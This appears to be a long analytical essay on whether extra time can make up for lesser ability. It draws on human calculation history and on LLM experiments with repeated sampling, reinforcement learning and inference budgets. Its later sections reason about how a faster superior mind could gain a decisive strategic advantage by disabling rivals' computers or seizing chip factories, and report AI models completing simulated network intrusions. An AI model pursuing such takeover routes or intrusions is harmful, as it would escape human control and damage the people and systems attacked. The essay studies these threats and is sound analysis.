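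Von Neumann was also interested in brains. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

The clerk's problem is easier than the brain's because the clerk has paper. In *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, Gács (1989) explains that if every part of a computer can fail, stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, which requires a great many parts working at once. He also reports that the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked whether a Turing machine could compute reliably if only its internal state were faulty and its tape were safe. A person whose attention wanders but whose notes last is in a similar position. Notes don't last for 130,000 years, though, so a clerk with that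 much work to do would also have to recopy the notebooks and check the copies.

### William Shanks and the digits of pi

Between 1850 and 1873, the Englishman William Shanks worked out 707 decimal places of pi by hand. According to American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014), he made a series of mistakes, beginning around place 530, that spoiled everything after it. Nobody noticed for about seventy years, and Time reported that people had accepted his figures with "unquestioning awe".

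According to *William Shanks*, a biography in MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, Shanks calculated new digits of pi all morning and checked them all afternoon. In 1944, D. F. Ferguson of the Royal Naval College calculated pi with a different formula and found that his value disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place. The disagreement remained after Ferguson rechecked his own work, and he eventually discovered that Shanks had left out two terms.

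Shanks had used a formula that expresses pi as the sum of two infinite series, and 707 places require about 650 terms. If a term is left out, checking the arithmetic of the others does not reveal the omission. Ferguson used a formula with different terms, so he was unlikely to make a matching mistake. An independent check of Shanks's earlier figures had stopped at 500 places, according to MacTutor, 28 places before the first wrong digit.

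Shanks's mistakes were also less damaging than the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes, because the first 527 places were still right. A slip in a late term of a series affects only the later digits, whereas a clerk simulating a Turing machine by hand who goes to the wrong state may follow the wrong rules from then on.

People who made mathematical tables for a living had quicker checks than repeating the whole calculation. One was to subtract each entry from the next, then do the same with the results. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, the first differences are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the second differences are all 2. If somebody writes 26 instead of 25, the second differences become 2, 2, 3, 0 and 3, which reveals the mistake and where it is. This works for any table whose entries change smoothly, but the steps of a program generally don't change that way.

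People doing long computations by hand also checked for errors by having the same calculation done twice. Nevil Maskelyne, who ran the British *Nautical Almanac* from the 1760s, had two people calculate the same tables separately and a third compare the results. He dismissed two of these workers after finding that they had copied from each other, since their agreement was then no evidence that the results were correct.

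A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggested bookkeeping as a measure of human accuracy, and called it "painfully slow and error-prone". Double-entry bookkeepers record every transaction in two accounts, so the totals must balance. This check reveals a wrong figure in one account, but not one that the bookkeeper copied into both. The commenter gave no error rates, and the rate of one in 1,000 used above is only an illustration.

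### Language models with the procedure supplied

Researchers have measured the same problem more precisely in language models. The results below are for models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date, but the way the errors accumulate is still informative.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested language models on puzzles of increasing length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

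"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) mainly compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with versions that don't. In thinking mode, Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time. But models began to fail at around eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Performance didn't improve, and accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that the models were poor at following logical steps.

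A small, constant error rate would produce much the same collapse. Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 370 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.0015% |

But a constant error rate can't be the full explanation, because it would not depend on the number of disks. Claude made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before the 50th move with twelve. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were well under their output limit.

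*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests didn't distinguish reasoning from "typing". It objects that answers were limited in length and that some puzzles in the study had no solution. The unsolvable puzzles don't affect the Tower of Hanoi results, because that puzzle always has a solution. The length limit matters only for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, eight disks need about 2,500 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. The reply's more convincing point is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how difficult it is to find. Tower of Hanoi solutions are long but repetitive, so they mostly test whether a model can carry out many steps without a mistake.

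Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the ability to carry out many simple steps without error. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best open model in the main test had less than a 50% chance of staying correct for 15 turns.

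Their error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set that included some wrong ones. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same weakness, but models with a thinking mode didn't. Telling models to recheck their totals did not fully solve the problem, because they sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking. Removing older turns from the model's context helped considerably.

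The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one go and be right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step had been equally likely to go wrong, these results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini.

Sinha and colleagues tested voting by taking several answers from one of Google's smaller models at each turn and keeping the most common. This used as much computing as writing out the model's reasoning would have. The model did only slightly better than with a single answer, and much worse than when it reasoned step by step. One likely reason is that all the answers were based on the same record, including the same earlier mistakes, so they tended to be wrong together. In a version with two words per turn, the model was usually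 wrong when it answered directly, and voting can't help if a wrong answer is the most common one.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues avoided both problems when they attempted the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error in 1,000 moves, a single attempt would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, and made a fresh request for every move:

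1. The request contained the general strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the record.
2. The model replied with the next move and the position that would result.
3. A program discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead.
5. The winning position went into the request for the next move.

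The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The third step was to discard long or badly formatted replies, because errors weren't independent. These replies seemed to be a sign that the model had become confused. About one in 1,000 replies of ordinary length was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened considerably more often when the program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Even when it discarded them, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

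Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, and say they wanted to test execution alone. They supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. An ordinary computer counted the votes and stored the positions, so their system had the infallible voter that von Neumann couldn't assume and the safe tape that Blum asked about.

Still, the experiment strongly supports the reply to the commenter who thought people were too inaccurate. A processor that makes a mistake every thousand steps can complete a million steps if somebody organises the work well. A person who made every Tower of Hanoi move three times, taking ten seconds each time, would need almost exactly a year without sleep.

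### Mistakes that voting can't remove

Repetition removes slips of attention, which rarely happen twice in the same place, but not errors caused by a false belief. If a clerk thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, all three tries will give 54 and the vote won't catch the error. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* considered this pattern, in which a person always fails at 5% of the *types* of task, and thought it wouldn't be hard to work around. This is right for arithmetic, since the clerk can double 7 × 4 to get 56, just as Ferguson caught Shanks's omission by using another formula. The same participant considered long spells of unreliable work, which a clerk could deal with by repeating each step on a different day.

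Mistaken beliefs that many people share are harder to correct, because adding people doesn't make their votes independent. Even if the votes were independent, when each person has a 40% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 people will be right only about 2% of the time. The astronomers who blamed a hidden planet for the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit all trusted Newton's theory, so they could not have found the real error by repeating their calculations more carefully.

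Voting also requires answers that people can compare. Meyerson and colleagues counted two votes as agreeing only if the moves were identical, though they suggest a language model could judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If a hundred novelists each write the next sentence of a book, probably no two sentences will match, so somebody has to judge which is best. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that checking every move, as they did, may not be feasible in less structured fields.

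Reliability therefore reduces to time for a known procedure with small, checkable steps. A careless clerk can match a careful one by taking two to four times as long, and this factor hardly changes as the task gets longer. This is enough for the reduction argument's premise that a person can execute any program.

Bostrom's hardest problems are different because nobody can verify their intermediate steps separately. If such a problem took 10,000 steps and the clerk could compare only finished answers, the clerk would need about 22,000 complete attempts, on average, to get one right. The clerk could recognise the right answer if there were a quick way to check it, but would otherwise have to wait for two answers to match and hope that they weren't both wrong in the same way. A problem with a million steps would take more than 10⁴³⁰ attempts.

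## How far extra time makes up for ability in measured systems

Extra time can make up for carelessness, and researchers have also tested whether it makes up for a lack of ability. They mostly use AI models, because an experimenter can let a weaker model work longer and measure exactly how much computing it uses. Thinking time here means *inference compute*, the computing a model spends on answering rather than on training. Two models pass the uniform speed-up test only if the exchange rate between them, *k*, is the same on every task.

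### Trading training for thinking time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes an early experiment in which compute used in training could replace compute used during play at an unusually regular rate. The experiment used many players of the board game Hex, built with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. To reach the same standard of play, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed about a tenth as much during a game. Two players whose training compute differed tenfold would therefore roughly pass the test for Hex, with a *k* of about 10. But Hex is only one task, with fixed rules and a definite winner.

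*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compared a small language model that had extra inference compute with a model 14 times as large, keeping total compute equal. The small model could do better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. The best way to use the extra compute depended on how hard the problem was, and adjusting the method to the difficulty was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and choosing the one that scored best.

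*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern: with extra compute, a model that is too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures, a competent one improves a lot, and a very strong one has little left to gain. The same model can be too weak for one task, competent at another and very strong at a third. The book therefore favors a separate exchange rate for each combination of task, checker and method over a single rate.

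### What a task-dependent exchange rate means

The simplest way to use extra time is to try again. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that model A's chance on each try is *p*_A and model B's is *p*_B. To match each of A's tries, B needs

*k* = log(1 − *p*_A) / log(1 − *p*_B)

tries of its own. The number *n* has dropped out, so on any single problem *k* is the same however long the two models work. They can fail the speed-up test only because *k* changes from one problem to another, or because one of them has no chance at all. The chances in this table are invented.

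| A's chance per try | B's chance per try | Tries B needs for each of A's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 105 |
| 1% | 0 | no number is enough |

If B ran 14 times faster, it would beat A on the problem in the first row, equal A on the one in the second, and still lose on the other two.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) finds that a model's chance of success falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose system A gets each step right 95% of the time and system B 90% of the time, and nobody can check a step before the end. B then needs about 15 tries for each of A's when the chain has 50 steps, about 220 when it has 100, and about 50,000 when it has 200. This ratio, *k*, grows without limit as the chain gets longer, even though the difference in reliability at each step is small and constant.

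Real gains from extra compute are often smaller than the formula suggests. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) sorted 1,000 questions by how often a model solved them in 20 tries, then gave the model 15 to 20 times as much compute. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on the medium ones, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. If the model had had an 8.4% chance of solving each hard question on every try, and a perfect checker had picked out any right answer, 15 tries would have raised accuracy on the hard questions to 73%. Presumably the model had almost no chance on many of them, or failed to recognise some of its own right answers.

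### Base models and their trained versions

The best measured support for the reduction argument comes from comparing a model with a better-trained version of itself. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then often improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. The trained version is much better at mathematics on a single try. This may be because it has acquired new abilities, or because it finds sooner what the base model would have found eventually.

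Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both versions many tries at each problem and counted the problems with at least one right answer. Brown and colleagues had used the same measure in their 2024 work on repeated sampling. Yue's team tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. These are the results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems that were not in its reinforcement training:

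| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found that training nearly tripled a model's success on a single try, but with 256 tries the base model solved more problems. On another set of mathematics problems, a larger base model led its trained version by about nine points after 128 tries. In a 2024 mathematics contest with 30 problems, one base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For two problems the researchers examined closely, the trained model's answers were ones the base model was already likely to write. They conclude that training helps a model find right answers more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

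The base model does not always lead, even in the paper's own data. In its comparison of six training methods, three of the trained models scored a fraction of a point higher than the base model after 256 tries on the 821 problems. In programming, a trained model solved one problem that its base model had missed.

This favours the reductionist in one respect, because with at most a few hundred times as many tries, the worse reasoner could do almost everything the better one could. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. Their result is interesting because 128 or 1,024 tries were enough.

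Yet the two versions fail the uniform speed-up test. Extra tries can never lower this kind of score, so if the trained model were a sped-up copy of the base model, it would score at least as high whenever both had the same number of tries. Instead, it scores higher when both have few tries and lower when both have many. Training raised its chances on many problems and lowered them on others, in some cases to a level too low for the experiment to detect, so no single *k* can describe the change.

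Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of tries they tested. It gained ability by learning from a better reasoner, like the person who studies a superior mind's explanations.

### Lucky guesses and problems at zero

Critics object that a right answer doesn't prove right reasoning. Many contest answers are short numbers, which a model can reach through errors that cancel out, and 256 tries give it many chances to do so by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked a sample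 of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's successful answers to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. They got similar results in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. But they checked the reasoning for only a few problems, and Wen and colleagues, who checked many, relied on a fallible judge. If Wen's team is right, the curves don't cross, which would remove one reason for rejecting a uniform *k* without showing that *k* is uniform.

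Other critics look for problems that the base model never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested an image-reading model on mazes. On mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, the base model failed in up to 512 tries, while the trained model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The paper's inference is that the base model could not produce valid solutions to these mazes.

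The data don't fully support that inference. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success per try could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a level at which a run of *n* failures would happen about 5% of the time. For 512 failures, the limit is 0.6%. If the trained model had a 10% chance on a particular maze, the base model's failures on that maze would show only that *k* was at least 18. Failures on many mazes of the same kind make a much larger *k* likely, but they can't show that *k* is infinite.

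*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made a fair number of problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but that as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both camps could be right about different stages of training, because prolonged training can eventually favour promising steps that the model rarely took at first. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) sides mostly with Yue and finds that current methods mainly preserve what the base model can solve. Researchers still disagree about which effect is larger. Either way, the trained model's advantage varies from problem to problem, which is enough to fail the test.

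### Longer budgets for people and newer models

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compared AI agents with human experts in RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine learning research tasks. The agents worked faster and led when both sides had two hours, but people gained more from each additional hour and led when both had longer. If the only difference had been that people were slower, they would have trailed at every time budget.

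The agents in that comparison are now old. The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured how newer models use very large token budgets, but it did not compare them with humans. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks, and added earlier results for hacking tasks. They set the token limit far higher than evaluators usually do and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The gains are averages over the six models.

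| Tasks | Usual limit in tokens | New limit | Increase | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work with typed commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
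| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The two software tests provide little evidence, because their usual limits are already high. Using ten times as many tokens raised mathematics scores by nearly 12 points, but using 625 times as many barely raised medical scores. A model that trailed another by a few points on the medical questions would be unlikely to catch up just by writing for longer.

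A weaker model might still catch up by starting again. When McFadyen and colleagues divided each budget among ten separate runs and counted the best result, the success rate on the medical questions rose from 50% to 78%. For advanced mathematics it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On all five sets of tasks, newer models tended to gain less from restarting than older ones. So *k* depends on how the weaker model uses its time as well as on the task.

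McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways a newer model can improve: solving tasks that older models don't solve, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks in all six areas the researchers analysed and were more reliable in five. They used clearly fewer tokens in only four, which did not include advanced mathematics. We would not expect this pattern if newer models were merely faster, because the savings in tokens would then explain most of their progress. In mathematics, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, also stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones did.

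The models seem to differ in more than speed, but the evidence is limited. The mathematics set had only 12 problems, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data. All the models also used the same simple set-up, and a better one might have improved the older models' results.

Most of the unsuccessful runs in mathematics didn't end for lack of time, either. The researchers stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models received no feedback, 94% of the mathematics runs ended this way, and 6% used up their tokens. Bostrom wondered how long a human-like mind could work on one problem before it fell into a rut, and these models often did so within a few submissions.

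### Open problems at a fixed price

The hardest recent test uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

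Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra is probably better at these conjectures than the other four models, but that doesn't show it can do something they couldn't do at any speed. The scores alone don't prove even that Astra is better, since a model with a 3% chance on every conjecture would score zero about 13% of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each failed both conjectures once.

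The size of the difference is unknown. Astra's solutions cost between $47 and $271 for one conjecture and between $154 and $249 for the other. A model that needed seven times as much money as Astra would have to spend at least $329 to solve either one, so it would score zero at $300. So would a model that needed a billion times as much, or one that could never find the proofs. The result is therefore consistent with a *k* of seven, a billion or infinity.

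(Dollars are also an imperfect measure of thinking. Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol could write roughly twice as much for the same money.)

A zero can be misleading, as Astra's own failures show. With larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, Astra solved three more conjectures. The cheapest solutions to these cost $363, $405 and $617. At $300, all three had counted as failures, like the conjectures it never solved. One of the three solutions came from the original run, in which Astra had nearly twice the intended budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices. Epoch AI did not count that solution in the score.

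More money didn't always help. Astra made 172 further unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Yet some of those conjectures may not have been far out of reach. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that those 17 were soluble, but not that Astra would have solved them with more time.

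To learn more about *k*, an experimenter would have to raise the weaker models' budgets in steps, to $3,000, $30,000 and beyond. A success would give a value of *k* for that conjecture, while continued failure would only raise the lower limit on *k*. No such experiment can show that *k* is infinite, so showing that a mind could never find a particular proof requires an argument about how that mind searches, like the one about the mind that tries every arrangement of dominoes.

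### From related models to different minds

All these experiments compare systems that are much more alike than the minds in Bostrom's claim. A base model and its trained version have nearly all the same knowledge. Successive models from one company probably have similar designs and much of the same training text. Bostrom means a gap at least as large as the one between people and chimpanzees. Even if similar systems can match each other with a few hundred tries, very different ones may not be able to. *The Invisible Leash* makes the related point that reinforcement learning seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

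In another respect, experiments with repeated sampling probably underestimate what a weaker but patient human mind could do. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that what a model gains from extra inference compute usually stays within the current episode. A model that makes 256 separate tries learns nothing from one try to the next. A person with the same extra time could study, practise and return to the problem with new ideas.

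Most of the experiments also supply a reliable way to tell which answer is right, which a mind working alone might lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain depended on a scorer who gave credit for the best answer in each run. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tasks, and fell furthest on the medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

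## Deadlines, rivals and strategic advantage

Extra time helps a slower mind only if its answer is still useful when it is ready. During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour weather forecast by hand between shifts as an ambulance driver in France. He started from weather records for 20 May 1910 and worked out how the pressure and wind would change at two points. In his 1922 book about the work, he wrote that it had taken "the best part of six weeks".

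Richardson was testing a method on old weather, so nobody was waiting for the result. His forecast was badly wrong because of faults in the data, although forecasters today use essentially the same method. Even a perfect forecast would have come too late for anyone who needed it. NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* notes that a six-hour forecast is not much use if it takes weeks to produce.

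Six weeks was probably an underestimate. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, notes that Richardson expected 32 practised people, each ten times as fast as he had been, to do the same calculation in three hours. That implies 960 hours of his own work, or 40 days without sleep. Lynch thinks Richardson more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

Richardson also imagined a hall where 64,000 human computers would calculate the world's weather as fast as it changed. Lynch finds that this would take 204,800 people. Working five times faster than the weather, to produce forecasts early enough to be useful, would take more than a million.

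By Lynch's figures, one practised person working without a break would need 70 years to calculate the next three hours of the world's weather. The same person running a million times faster would finish in 37 minutes. Both would follow the same instructions and write down the same numbers, but only the faster one would finish in time to predict the weather.

### Dennett on thinking in time

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He writes that a creature that can't work out what matters in its surroundings quickly enough to look after itself isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. He means speed relative to the surroundings. In a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could think a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing.

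One of his examples is a brain in a two-dimensional world. On a flat surface, the wires connecting its many parts would have to cross, but signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any pattern of connections, though the waiting would make it think more slowly.

Dennett also imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. He thinks we may therefore say that the fast machine literally has a mind and refuse to say the same of the slow one.

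That last step is the least convincing. The slow machine could still prove theorems, which don't go out of date, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it has a mind because it can't catch a ball. But Dennett's point about control doesn't depend on what we call a mind. He imagines a supporter of President Reagan's missile defence programme who insists that the right software could be written, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. The reduction argument is no more reassuring if the question is who would win a contest.

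Dennett's two machines pass the uniform speed-up test, with a *k* of a million, because the test allows the slower machine a million times as long. A deadline gives both machines the same time on the clock. Suppose that a task takes the slower machine *W* hours, so that it takes the faster one *W*/*k* hours, and that they have *T* hours to finish. Only the faster machine succeeds if

*W*/*k* ≤ *T* < *W*

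If *k* is a million and the deadline is one week, this covers every task that would take the slower machine between one week and about 19,000 years. For these tasks, a difference in speed alone has the same effect on the result as an inability to do the task.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Deadlines also matter in the contests for world domination that most concern Bostrom. Whether a lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage depends on what rivals can do at the time, and what they could do eventually makes no difference. The argument that a superior mind could gain such an advantage goes roughly like this:

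1. In a contest, the outcome depends on what each side can do before the situation changes.
2. A superior mind could do things in that time that its rivals couldn't.
3. Some of these things would be enough to win, and would prevent the rivals from catching up afterwards.
4. The superior mind could therefore win even if its rivals would have matched it later.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. A company that releases a better product a year before its competitors has an advantage, but the competitors usually copy the product and keep competing. A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the others, for example by disabling their computers or taking control of the factories that make their chips. Extra time then doesn't help the losing side, because it no longer has the means to use it.

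The argument doesn't depend on whether the superior mind is faster or thinks better, so proving that quality is only speed and memory would not show that such a mind is safe. A mind running a million times faster than ours, which Bostrom thinks physically possible, could do centuries of thinking about a rival's move in a few hours. The danger is also not evidence for Bostrom's claim about quality, since it would exist without any difference in quality.

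In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates two ways that machines could get far ahead of people. In an *intelligence explosion*, a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a still better one, which does the same in turn. In a *speed explosion*, the machines only get faster. Suppose that designers with human ability can double the speed of computers with every two years of work. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The total stays below four years, however many doublings there are.

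In this example, the first ten doublings take all but the last 34 hours of the four years and make the machines 1,024 times as fast. The next ten happen within those 34 hours and bring the speed-up to about a million.

Chalmers calls the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion logically independent, although he thinks they would work particularly well together. He also assumes that a machine doesn't become more intelligent merely by running faster. If the reduction argument is right, better designs would amount to more speed and memory, but the argument wouldn't rule out a speed explosion. Physical limits would eventually stop one, but Chalmers thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

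### Waiting for the world

The four-year total assumes that designers need only to think. If each new generation of chips also took six months to make and install, 20 doublings would take 14 years, ten of them spent waiting for factories. In general, if a project needs a certain amount of thinking and a certain amount of waiting, a mind that is *k* times faster completes it in

thinking time / *k* + waiting time

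If a ten-year project has five years of work that can be sped up and five years that cannot, a millionfold increase in speed would only cut the total to a little over five years.

A fast mind would also have to wait when it communicates. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's circumference, and a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that as a day and a half. If a person took a minute to answer its question, the wait would feel like nearly two years.

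A fast mind would often have to wait to learn, too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that practice improves their skills only when they get good feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and they face the same kind of task every day. Intelligence analysts face a different situation each time and may never learn whether their judgement was correct. A fast mind could practise chess against itself at its own speed, but to learn how a government responds to threats it would have to wait for the government to respond.

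Some things are hard to predict however fast the predictor thinks. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that small uncertainties accumulate until more computing power doesn't help. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days. A faster computer using the old measurements might not extend it at all.

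Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. In a tournament on predicting world events, the best amateur forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Although most of the questions were outside their own fields, they also did better than professional analysts with access to classified data. Sotala concludes only that it is "within the range of plausibility" for AI systems to become dominant within days or weeks. The tournament shows that typical human forecasts could be improved, but it is not evidence about how quickly anyone could act on a better forecast.

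Slow experiments don't limit all minds equally, either. Suppose that one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty, and that an engineer can test any group of parts together but each test takes a day. An engineer who tests the parts one at a time may need 999 days, no matter how fast they think. An engineer who always tests half the remaining suspects needs only ten. The advantage comes from choosing better experiments, and a faster mind with the first method couldn't match it. (A mind a million times faster would, however, have more than 2,700 years of thinking time between one test and the next, which is plenty of time to think of a better method.)

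### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Computer security is a contest with relatively few of these physical delays, and researchers have measured how well AI models do at part of it. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts.

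Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Under those conditions, a success rate of three in ten gives a 92% chance of at least one success in seven attempts, if the attempts are independent. But suppose that a defender who notices a failed attempt shuts the attacker out for good. If the defender notices half the failures, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%, however long it is willing to keep trying. If the defender notices every failure, the attacker gets only one chance to fail, so its chance of success is 30% and extra time for more attempts doesn't help.

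The institute then built harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a better protected network whose designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

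| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

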